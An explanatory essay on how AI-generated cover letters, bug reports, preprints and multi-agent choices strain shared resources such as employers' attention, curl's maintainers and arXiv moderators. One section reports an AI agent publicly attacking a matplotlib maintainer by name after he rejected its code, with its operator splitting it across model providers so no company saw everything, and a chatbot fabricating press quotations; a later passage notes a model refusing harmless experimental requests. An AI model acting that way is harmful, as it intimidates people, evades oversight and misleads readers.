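Other changes over those years could explain part of this. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) therefore studies a single event on the same website, Freelancer.com. On 19 April 2023, the site launched a tool that wrote a tailored cover letter with one click. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover more than 5 million letters for over 100,000 jobs during eight months of 2023.

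Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect on workers by comparing the change among those who had access with the change among those who didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the groups and any change that affects both equally. It relies on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel paths without the tool. One reason to doubt this is that workers with access sent about 19 bids in each week they were active, while the others sent about two. Another is that OpenAI had released GPT-4, a general-purpose model that could write good letters, a month before the tool appeared. Cui and colleagues have to assume that GPT-4's effect had settled by then.

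Cui and colleagues found that access raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 0.38 percentage points, or about 5%. Access led workers to use the tool for only about 12% of their letters. Dividing the 0.38 points by that share gives an estimated effect of using the tool of 3.2 points, or 44%. They call the callback result suggestive, because plausible departures from parallel paths could make it disappear. Narayanan's list uses the estimate from an earlier version of the study, 3.56 points, or 51%.

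The effect on the whole market was larger and clearer, although there was no second market to compare it with. After the launch, the link between how tailored a letter was and whether it led to a callback weakened by 52%. The weakening began in the first month and was greater among employers who had hired on the website before.

For letters written without the tool, the link also weakened, by 36%. Some of the people who wrote them may have used ChatGPT instead. But employers could not reliably tell who had written a letter unaided, so people who still did so got less credit for it. That loss is an externality of other applicants' use of AI.

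Employers relied more on work history. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the overall rates of interviews, hiring and completed jobs. In those first few months, the tool seems to have had more effect on which workers employers contacted than on how many they hired.

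### Who loses when letters carry no information

To find out which workers would lose, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. They assumed that more able workers find it easier to put effort into a letter. This let them infer each worker's ability, and the lowest pay the worker would accept, from the worker's price and writing time. They then simulated the same market with letters that took no effort to write, so employers had no reason to consider them.

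In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The table shows the change for workers at the extremes of both ability and the pay they need.

| | Lowest fifth by pay needed | Highest fifth by pay needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Most able fifth** | −15% | −24% |
| **Least able fifth** | +14% | +39% |

Without informative letters, workers compete mainly on price. This puts more capable workers at a disadvantage because they tend to need more pay. The other information employers can see about a worker, such as ratings and country, accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

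Average wages fall by 5%, and workers as a group are 4% worse off even after counting the time they save on writing, which is small because most letters took less than two minutes. Employers gain slightly because the lower wages more than offset the weaker workers. The total loss is only 1%, so a website that looked at overall figures could easily miss what happened to its best workers.

The simulation is close to a worst case for the loss of signal. Letters on the real website kept more than half their value to employers ($15 out of $26), and employers in the model can't replace them with a test or an interview. The results also depend on the assumption that time spent on a letter reflects ability, although the five-star ratings support that assumption.

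### When AI helps employers recognise good applicants

An engineer who writes poor English may seem less qualified in an application than a less skilled rival who writes well. If AI fixes the engineer's English, the employer can judge the engineer's skill more accurately.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model when AI makes it harder or easier to judge a sender's expertise from a pitch. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the sender's effort, expertise, boost from AI and random noise. The employer wants to know only the expertise. Suppose an expert's letter would score 8 without AI and a novice's 5. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 3 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1. If instead the expert's poor English holds the letter down to 6, and AI adds 3 points to it but only 1 to the novice's, the gap grows from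 1 point to 3.

Cowgill and colleagues ran experiments in which job applicants and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. On average, access to ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors about the writers' expertise by 4–9%. Evaluators also wanted 6–9% more of other, costlier evidence, such as background checks. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, and evaluators became more accurate.

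AI help that makes an application clearer may do less harm than help that tailors it to a particular job. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers, some of whom received algorithmic help with the writing in their résumés. Employers hired those people 8% more often and were no less satisfied with them. The tool mainly corrected spelling and grammar, so it made a person's experience easier to understand without inventing an interest in a particular job. Some of the additional hires may have come at the expense of applicants without the tool, so the experiment doesn't show that more people found work overall.

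The benefit to individual applicants is also uncertain. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations. AI mostly improved standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. According to a university newsletter, SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), the recruiters who judged letters in one of the experiments came from companies including Philips and Rabobank, and cared more about personal motivation and clear writing. Once recruiters knew that applicants were using AI, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

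On Freelancer.com, workers submitted more than three quarters of the AI tool's letters within a minute of generating them. Spending about three more minutes editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. This may be because workers spent longer on jobs that suited them, but in that case editing could still help employers identify suitable applicants.

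### What employers use instead

Work history is harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers don't have any. In the later part of Galdin and Silbert's data, 84% of the workers who applied for jobs on Freelancer.com had never been hired there. An employer who relies on past reviews will overlook most of these people, including the able ones.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) reaches a similar result in theory. In its model, an employer can see an applicant's credentials and work history but must judge other qualities from letters or take-home assignments. Some applicants are better than others at polishing these, and that skill is unrelated to skill at the job. As applicants' polishing skills become more unequal, the best hiring rule approaches one that ignores the letters and assignments.

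Qian and Yu propose that the employer hire people with strong records directly, without asking for a letter. Some of the others could qualify by meeting a standard so high that a weak applicant couldn't reach it even with excellent polishing. This would let in a few good people whom a rule based on records would exclude, but it would still miss those who are bad at polishing. Qian and Yu also describe work by Ashlagi and colleagues, who found that a fairly cheap extra assessment can give inexperienced applicants another chance.

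A supervised test or work sample may be fairer than a cover letter ever was, because it can measure how well applicants do the job rather than how well they write about it. But if it takes half a day, it favours people who can get time off work or find childcare. An unsupervised take-home test is easier to fit in, but applicants can more easily hand it to an AI agent. A referral is informative because the person making it risks their reputation, but relying on referrals excludes applicants who don't know anyone at the company. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts, which suit freelancers better than people who would have to leave a secure job to take one.

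Employers can also use AI to read applications, which saves time but may add a new kind of unfairness. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) had 11 AI models write letters for the same 500 candidates, and nine of those models score them. The evaluators consistently gave lower scores to letters from the two small models that people can run free on a laptop. Some also favoured their own letters. These preferences were much weaker when the evaluators could also see the CV. Even so, in the worst combination of models, about 8% of well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model that had written their letter. An applicant may therefore need to pay for the right AI model to avoid a disadvantage.

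Qian and Yu point out that an employer has little reason to stop asking for cover letters it no longer learns anything from, because the applicants spend the time writing them. If 60 people each spend an hour on a letter that doesn't affect the decision, they lose 60 hours without the employer losing any time.

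## Open-source maintainers and arXiv moderators under AI submissions

A bad bug report or scientific paper wastes the time of whoever reviews it, unlike an ignored cover letter, which wastes the applicant's time. Many reviewers of software and papers are volunteers, and their attention is a shared resource.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to find a security flaw in a well-known program, and five minutes later they have a report that names a function, describes a memory error and suggests a fix. A maintainer, who helps decide what goes into the program, has to read the function, work out whether an attacker could trigger the error, and try to reproduce it. If two maintainers each spend two hours on this, their combined time is 48 times what it took to produce the report.

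If one report in six describes a real flaw, the maintainers spend 24 hours for each flaw they find. If the share falls to one in twenty, they spend 80 hours. They can't ignore most of the reports, because any they skip might describe a flaw that lets criminals break into users' computers.

### False reports and the end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and billions of devices contain it. It is open source, which means that anyone can read, use and change the code. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, started complaining about AI-written reports in early 2024, according to *Curl shutters bug bounty program to stop AI slop*.

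In a July 2025 post, *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours. He classed about a fifth of that year's reports as AI slop, meaning worthless AI output. Only about one report in twenty described a real vulnerability. Most of the bad reports were therefore not obviously written by AI, though he may have failed to recognise some that were.

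In January 2026 the curl team spent "a good while" on a batch of seven reports, none of which described a vulnerability. Stenberg told the Swedish news site etn.se, in *cURL removes bug bounties*, that the project had to "brake the flood in order not to drown". The bounty ended on 31 January, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the money gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

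Suppose a bounty pays $1,000 for a valid report, and a careless AI-written report has a 1% chance of being valid. Sending one earns $10 on average, which is good pay for five minutes of work but not for a day. The bounty worked while reports were hard to write, but once AI could write them quickly, people could make money by guessing.

Ending the bounty also takes money away from careful researchers. Someone who spends two days on a report with a 50% chance of success could once expect $500 on average, but can now earn only credit. Joshua Rogers, one such researcher, who is known for finding bugs with AI, still told etn.se that the decision was a great idea.

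The project also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to the code-sharing site GitHub. Stenberg soon called this a mistake. From 1 March the project accepted reports on HackerOne again but still didn't pay for them, according to his post *curl security moves again* (2026).

When curl ended its bug bounty, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have prevented those fixes, while removing the reward mainly discourages people who don't care whether their report is true.

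### An agent's attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Maintainers have to check submissions and also reject the bad ones. In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected one.

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in Python. An account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a small change that might make the code run faster. The account was responding to a task the maintainers had labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026).

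Projects leave such tasks for newcomers to learn on. An experienced maintainer could often do the task in less time than it takes to review a beginner's attempt, but the beginner may go on to contribute for years. If an agent does it instead, the project gets the small improvement but loses the chance to train a newcomer. Matplotlib had opened this task only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, so Shambaugh closed the agent's request.

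The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people leave AI agents working unattended. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh, accusing him by name of prejudice and gatekeeping.

The person running the agent later came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment to test whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had switched between AI models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

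Shambaugh then suffered a second harm from AI when the news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed statements to him that he had never made. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the reporters asked a chatbot for quotations and that it invented some because his blog blocks AI agents.

One incident is not evidence that such attacks are common. But if maintainers come to expect them, a rejection that used to take a minute might need a careful explanation, and some volunteers would accept weak code or stop reviewing to avoid the trouble.

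### Rules on AI contributions

Other projects have adopted rules about AI-written code, with different aims. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned it in April 2024, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, banned it in 2025, mainly because it was unclear who owned the copyright. Fedora, another version of Linux, decided in October 2025 to allow AI help if contributors take responsibility for the result and disclose substantial use.

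LLVM, a set of tools that turn source code into programs a computer can run, has a policy that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. Contributors must read everything an AI wrote before submitting it and be able to answer questions about it. The project also asks people not to use AI for its "good first issues", which are tasks meant for newcomers.

A ban is simple to state, but maintainers can't reliably tell who has broken it, and it excludes people who use AI carefully. A disclosure rule also depends on honesty, though honest contributors lose less by obeying it. LLVM's requirement is easier to test. A reviewer can ask why the code handles an empty file the way it does, and a contributor who hasn't read the code will struggle to reply. However, the contributor could paste the question into a chatbot, which would waste more of the reviewer's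 time.

LLVM's rule restores some of the effort that contributing code used to take, because a person who must understand 500 lines of code before sending them can't send 20 such changes in a day. Contributors used to spend most of that effort on typing and debugging, which helped reviewers only indirectly, but under the rule they spend it on checking the code, which saves reviewers work.

### Real flaws that maintainers have no time to fix

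Better AI models could solve the problem of false reports and still leave maintainers with too much to do. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find security flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and publishes a ledger of its findings.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger of 2 November, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). That would mean maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reports they had received.

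Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher figure, 629, or about 12%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. He also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its products at the end of its critique. The table shows the dashboard's main figures (Anthropic, 2026).

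| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after this check | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Even the 12% figure makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports were new. By VulnCheck's figures, Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries in the eight weeks before 2 November. A maintainer who receives a complicated report in October may reasonably need until December to fix the flaw, test the fix and release it.

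The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but this figure doesn't measure how many reports were useful. It includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and ones that maintainers don't plan to fix. It also excludes the 63% of reports that nobody outside Anthropic checked, which Anthropic warns may contain false positives.

curl's experience suggests that the warning is justified. In May, Stenberg described five Mythos findings that had arrived as "confirmed". After hours of checking, his team was left with one vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were limitations that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

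By early November Anthropic had sent curl 45 more reports, Poireault writes, and the project had published 34 of them. Of those, it had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be low-severity vulnerabilities, and it had yet to assess the other nine. So 24% of the 25 assessed reports were real, a far higher rate than the one in twenty of 2025 but far below 94.2%.

In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic says maintainers have gone from receiving "mostly slop" to high-quality reports. That may be true of most projects but not of curl. People have searched curl's code for flaws for decades, so fewer serious ones are left to find.

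### When more good reports help

Suppose a team can handle ten reports a month, and one in five describes a serious flaw. If ten reports arrive, the team fixes two serious flaws. If 100 arrive and the team picks ten at random, it still fixes two on average. But if each report has an accurate severity rating, the team can fix ten serious flaws. More sound reports can therefore help a great deal, provided that someone has sorted them by severity.

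Inaccurate ratings remove most of this benefit. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Suppose 92 of the team's 100 reports carry a high rating, including all 20 serious ones. Picking ten of those 92 would yield about 2.2 serious flaws on average, compared with 2 from picking ten of the 100 at random.

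Anthropic publishes the details of each flaw on a schedule meant to give maintainers time to fix it first. A team with a long backlog of unread reports may miss that deadline, and attackers can then read about a flaw they can still exploit.

Several people with similar AI tools may also report the same flaw. VulnCheck found that duplicates in the ledger rose from two in early September to about 1,670 in early November. A maintainer still has to read enough of each duplicate to recognise it as one.

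Holding reports back is also risky, because an attacker might find the same flaw. So far that risk seems to have been small for the flaws that became public. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. But that figure leaves out unpublished flaws, which may interest attackers most.

*About this dashboard* says that Anthropic's teams contact maintainers according to how severe the findings are and how many reports the maintainers already receive. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. The service's page, *OSS Scanner*, acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed and recommends the service only to those that can keep up with serious, verified reports.

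Asking maintainers first is better than sending them thousands of uninvited reports, since a project that can't handle them can decline. But asking doesn't reduce the work. Anthropic lacks the people to check most of what its models find, and under this arrangement the maintainers check it instead.

Maintainers could also use AI to write the fixes. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for its models to help with this and other security work, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. But somebody has to check AI-written fixes too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six complicated vulnerabilities. The models rarely succeeded. Their fixes often blocked only some of the ways an attacker could use the flaw, and sometimes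 changed how the program behaved. Newer models may well do better, and the six vulnerabilities were unusually hard, so the result is weak evidence about simple bugs.

Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity security flaws only as public posts. Projects usually keep security reports secret until they have a fix, so only a few trusted people can work on them. Once a report is public, any contributor can help. Attackers can read it too, but that matters less when the flaw could do little damage.

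### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Moderators at arXiv decide whether a paper is genuine research and belongs in the subject its author chose. Unlike a journal's reviewers, they don't check whether its results are correct. This takes much less time per paper than peer review, but at three minutes each, September's submissions alone would have needed about 2,000 hours, roughly a month's full-time work for a dozen people.

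arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. Had the earlier rate of growth continued, the latest figure would have been about 24,700. September's papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five submissions.

arXiv had already tried to deter careless use of AI. Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension, CERN Courier (2026) reports, but arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist. The rule does nothing about a paper whose author has checked the references but has very little to say. Moderators were also seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", as Boboris puts it.

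Since 1 October each person may submit at most two papers to arXiv per calendar month. According to a summary by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit applies across all subjects and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. A separate limit of three active submissions at a time had been in place since 2024. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

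Submissions rose 4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit didn't reverse the growth, but it may have had some effect, since October is often busier than September and the total might have been higher without the limit.

A cap on each person's submissions doesn't limit how many people submit. In the table's invented example, most people submit one paper a month and a few submit six.

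| Papers each person has ready | People | Submitted without a cap | Submitted with a cap of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,000 | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | **30,000** | **35,000** | **33,000** |

The cap removes two thirds of the papers from the most prolific group but only 6% of the total. If the number of people in each group then grows by 10%, the total reaches 36,300, which is more than before the cap. People who submit one paper could also submit two within the cap, so the same 30,000 people could send up to 60,000 papers a month.

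AI probably increases both the number of people who write papers and the number of papers each person writes. Someone who would never have finished a paper without AI may now produce one a year, and a monthly limit on submissions won't affect them.

The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit. Six colleagues who write all their papers together could post 12 a month, two each. arXiv could prevent this by counting each paper against all its authors, but then a student could not submit their only paper that month if a professor who co-wrote it already had two.

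The cap is better at restraining a single person who sends dozens of papers. It also gives anyone with more than two papers a reason to submit only their best, especially since rejected papers count toward the limit.

### What the cap costs productive authors

Avasthi argues that the limit holds back legitimate research. A scientist who uses automated laboratory equipment and has agents analyse data overnight can get from a question to a result in days instead of months. Avasthi says this is still human science, because people choose the questions and judge the results.

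Under the cap, a mathematician who works alone and finishes five papers in October can post two that month, two in November and the last in December. During those two months, somebody else may publish the last paper's result first, and others may waste time on a problem the mathematician has already solved. The mathematician could put the paper on a personal website in the meantime, but fewer people would find it there.

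The limit of two submissions a month mostly burdens people who work alone or in small groups, since members of larger groups can take turns submitting. It also burdens people with unusual ideas. Submitting a paper that a moderator is likely to reject risks wasting one of the two submissions, so a prolific author has a reason to submit something safer.

The cap's drawbacks are harder to justify because it can't ensure that the papers it delays are worse than the ones it lets through. It depends only on how many papers a person has submitted, so an author's excellent third paper has to wait until next month even if someone else's worthless first paper goes to the moderators today.

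## Experiments with groups of AI agents sharing a scarce resource

When submissions to a court or a preprint site surge, nobody can say exactly how much of the rise is due to AI. But researchers can put a group of AI agents in a simple game, change one thing at a time and measure the effect. Many of these games derive from a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that people enjoy only when it isn't too crowded.

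### The congestion game

In what economists call a congestion game, a choice becomes less attractive as more agents make it. For example, 100 agents might each decide, at the same time and without talking to each other, whether to go to a bar with room for 60. Going is worthwhile only if the bar isn't overfull.

No fixed rule works if everyone follows it. If all 100 agents expect a quiet bar, they all turn up, and if they all expect a crowded one, nobody does and the 60 places go unused. The puzzle therefore has "no purely deductive solution" (*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, 2026).

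The agents do much better when they decide at random. If each agent independently goes with probability 0.6, about 60 come, give or take 5. The bar is still overfull on 46% of nights, but usually by only a few agents. If each goes with probability 0.5, the bar is overfull on 2% of nights, but about ten places are empty on average.

This works only if the choices are independent. Choices are correlated when they move together because the agents share a model, a rule or information. If *N* agents each go with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the number who come is

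√(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)).

For the bar, the standard deviation of attendance is 4.9 when *ρ* is 0 and 49 when *ρ* is 1 and either everyone or no one comes. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises it to 16. When many people ask one AI model about a risky project, correlation at least lowers the chance that any of them will go ahead, but in the congestion game it only makes attendance less predictable.

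### When more sophisticated agents do worse

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource with room for between one and six of them. The agents ran on very small language models (GPT-2, Pythia and OPT) with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson argues that cheap devices without a reliable internet connection would use models of this size.

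The agents did not know the resource's capacity or how many rivals they had. In each round, a model received a list of how many agents had recently tried to use the resource, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next number. Separate code turned the prediction into a probability that there would be room. The agent then chose at random whether to try, with odds that depended on that probability. In some versions, agents also learned from their results whether to follow their model's forecast or act against it. In the most elaborate version, they could also join groups of agents with similar habits.

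Johnson compared these agents with a calculated baseline in which each agent flips a weighted coin. If there are two places for seven agents, each agent tries for one two sevenths of the time.

When there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, agents that flipped coins overloaded the resource least. When there were more places, agents with different models and the ability to learn did best, and overload fell almost to zero. With a single place, the most elaborate group overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, while coin flips would overload it in 26%. The agents in that group tended to split into two opposing camps of three, with one left over, and a camp of three fits into four places but not into one or two.

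The "intelligence" in the title therefore means the sophistication of the whole group, not the ability of any one model. The comparison also favours the coin-flippers, because Johnson set their odds using the capacity and the number of agents, information the other agents didn't have. He also programmed the mechanism by which agents form groups, so the experiment doesn't show that they would do so by themselves.

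Johnson reports that some individuals did very well while the group failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed their forecasts in the most elaborate group won 84% of rounds. But an agent also wins by holding back when the resource is overloaded. The resource was usable in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least about nine in ten of those wins came from staying away.

A companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), had four agents running on commercial models compete for two places. Larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for coin flips. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in other ways, such as the personalities described in the prompts, so model size may not explain the gap.

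Those personalities made a large difference. When three agents on large models competed for one place, they overloaded it in 25% of rounds if their prompts described them as cautious and in 89% if their prompts described them as optimistic. The optimists tried to get in about 90% of the time. Three agents who try that often would overload a single place in 97% of rounds even if they chose independently. Similar agents can therefore overload a resource because each tries to use it too often, even if their choices from round to round are unrelated.

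Caution had a disadvantage too. Across all the experiments, about a quarter of the agents rarely tried to get the resource, and their longest run without it averaged 73.5 rounds, in games of at most 100.

### One warning for every driver

In a commuting study by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, agents do change their minds together. The researchers gave 50 agents, all running on OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 mini, a daily choice between two identical roads. Each road takes 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes when everyone uses it. The average trip is shortest, at 60 minutes, when the drivers split evenly, and would take 60.8 minutes if they all flipped coins.

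Each agent had a record of the roads it had taken and its travel times over the previous five days. The researchers varied what other information it received each morning, and ran each version ten times, with 60 rounds per run.

| Daily message | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
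| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 |

Without a message, almost all the agents switched roads every day, so the traffic jam moved with them. The tip alone produced a fairly even split. But when the researchers added a one-sentence warning, about 96% of the agents ended up on the same road, because nearly all avoided the road they expected the others to choose. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. The agents still hadn't corrected this when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

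People did much better than the agents. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants to play in groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter journeys. Groups that saw yesterday's times averaged 62.0 minutes, compared with 73 for groups of 20 agents. Groups that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8 minutes, compared with 96 for the agents. Some people nearly always took the road that had been less crowded and others nearly always avoided it, so their habits roughly cancelled out. By contrast, among 100 agents that received the warning, 98 took the less crowded road on fewer than a tenth of days.

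Another 240 people shared the roads with agents, and everyone received the tip and the warning. The table shows average travel times in minutes, with the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People | Agents | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

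As the number of agents rose, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, the people's journeys were about 37 minutes shorter than the agents'. If each agent had been driving for somebody, the agents' mistake would have lengthened the journeys of those who delegated the choice and benefited those who chose for themselves, so the externality in this game was positive.

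Giving the agents different information helped. When 5 of 20 agents received the tip and warning and the rest received yesterday's times, the average was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when nobody received the warning and 95 when everyone did. About 70% of agents who saw the times took the less crowded road, but only 4% of those with the warning did. Giving 30% of agents the warning and the rest the times should therefore send about half of the agents to each road.

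The warning's effect varied a lot between models. It added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before answering, its average with the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But when the newer GPT-6 Luna reasoned at its default setting, almost all the agents crowded onto one road even without the warning. All the prompts asked agents to consider how other drivers might react, which may have encouraged them to avoid the obvious choice.

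### Correct information and an idle server

The warning was a self-defeating forecast, but agents can also crowd together in response to information that is true and useful. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested this with 16 agents that each had one job for a server to process before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but an outdated official status report still listed it as unavailable. Server B worked throughout.

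An agent had to try a server that the report listed as down, and a 69-word explanation that server A could recover made it much more likely to do so. In one version of the test with GPT-6 Luna, the explanation cut missed deadlines from 61% to 7%.

The researchers then set up a situation with nine jobs left and one round to go. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete eight. Every agent saw a correct record that server A had just processed a job, but none could see what the others were choosing.

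Four of the five models (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to server A. It processed six jobs and rejected the others, while server B stood idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many requests to server B and completed only 4.88 jobs on average.

An agent that knew the other eight were choosing server A would choose server B, where its job was certain to succeed, instead of taking a six-in-nine chance. The agents didn't know that nine jobs remained, but telling Luna and Haiku this didn't solve the problem.

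The record still helped some groups. Sol completed 6.00 jobs with the record but only 2.12 without it, because its agents otherwise rarely used server A. The record made almost no difference for Luna and Haiku in this test, since many of their agents already chose server A without it.

### What private numbers and different roles changed

Agents that run on the same model and receive the same prompt all have the same probability of choosing a given server. If they choose independently, they complete the most jobs, 7.40 on average, when each chooses server A about 74% of the time. Most of the models chose server A nearly 100% of the time.

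Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each prompt, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. Both conditions used the same set of prompts, grouped differently, so any difference in the results had to come from whether agents in a group shared a number. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible eight.

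| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol sent about 74% of its requests to server A whether the agents in a group had the same number or different ones. With a shared number, however, agents in a group tended to choose the same server, and in seven of the 24 groups most agents went to the small server. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that correlation itself causes waste, because the agents' overall preferences hardly changed.

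Private numbers helped only the models that used them. Sol tended to choose server B when its number was high, while Haiku ignored the number. In a separate test, Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a private number. An explicit rule worked for both Sol and Haiku. When told to use server B if their number was below 0.22 and server A otherwise, they followed the rule exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A rule that covered only agents with low numbers backfired with Luna, because many of the agents that were free to choose also picked server B.

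Random numbers can't guarantee that all eight jobs are completed, because the number of agents that draw a low number varies. A fixed list that sends seven particular agents to server A and two to server B would complete all eight every time, but someone has to write the list.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents might work out such a division for themselves. In one of its games, two agents have to collect eight balls without communicating. At each step, both pick a ball at the same time, and if they pick the same one, neither gets it. Two identical agents with nothing to tell them apart can't reliably avoid this. Their chance of collecting all eight balls in four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%.

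Labelling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't help, because the agents couldn't tell from the labels which balls to take. When their prompts also asked them to work out a division of labour from the scene and take the part that matched their label, their success rate within ten steps was 99%, compared with 41% with ordinary prompting. Being alike is a handicap only when agents need to do different things. When the task required both agents to choose the same ball, ordinary prompting succeeded 97% of the time.

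### GovSim and the need for restraint

With other shared resources, everyone needs to do the same thing, which is to take less. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test of this. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to 100. The agents can therefore catch 50 in total every round indefinitely, but if they catch 60, only 80 will be there next time. They can discuss their plans between catches.

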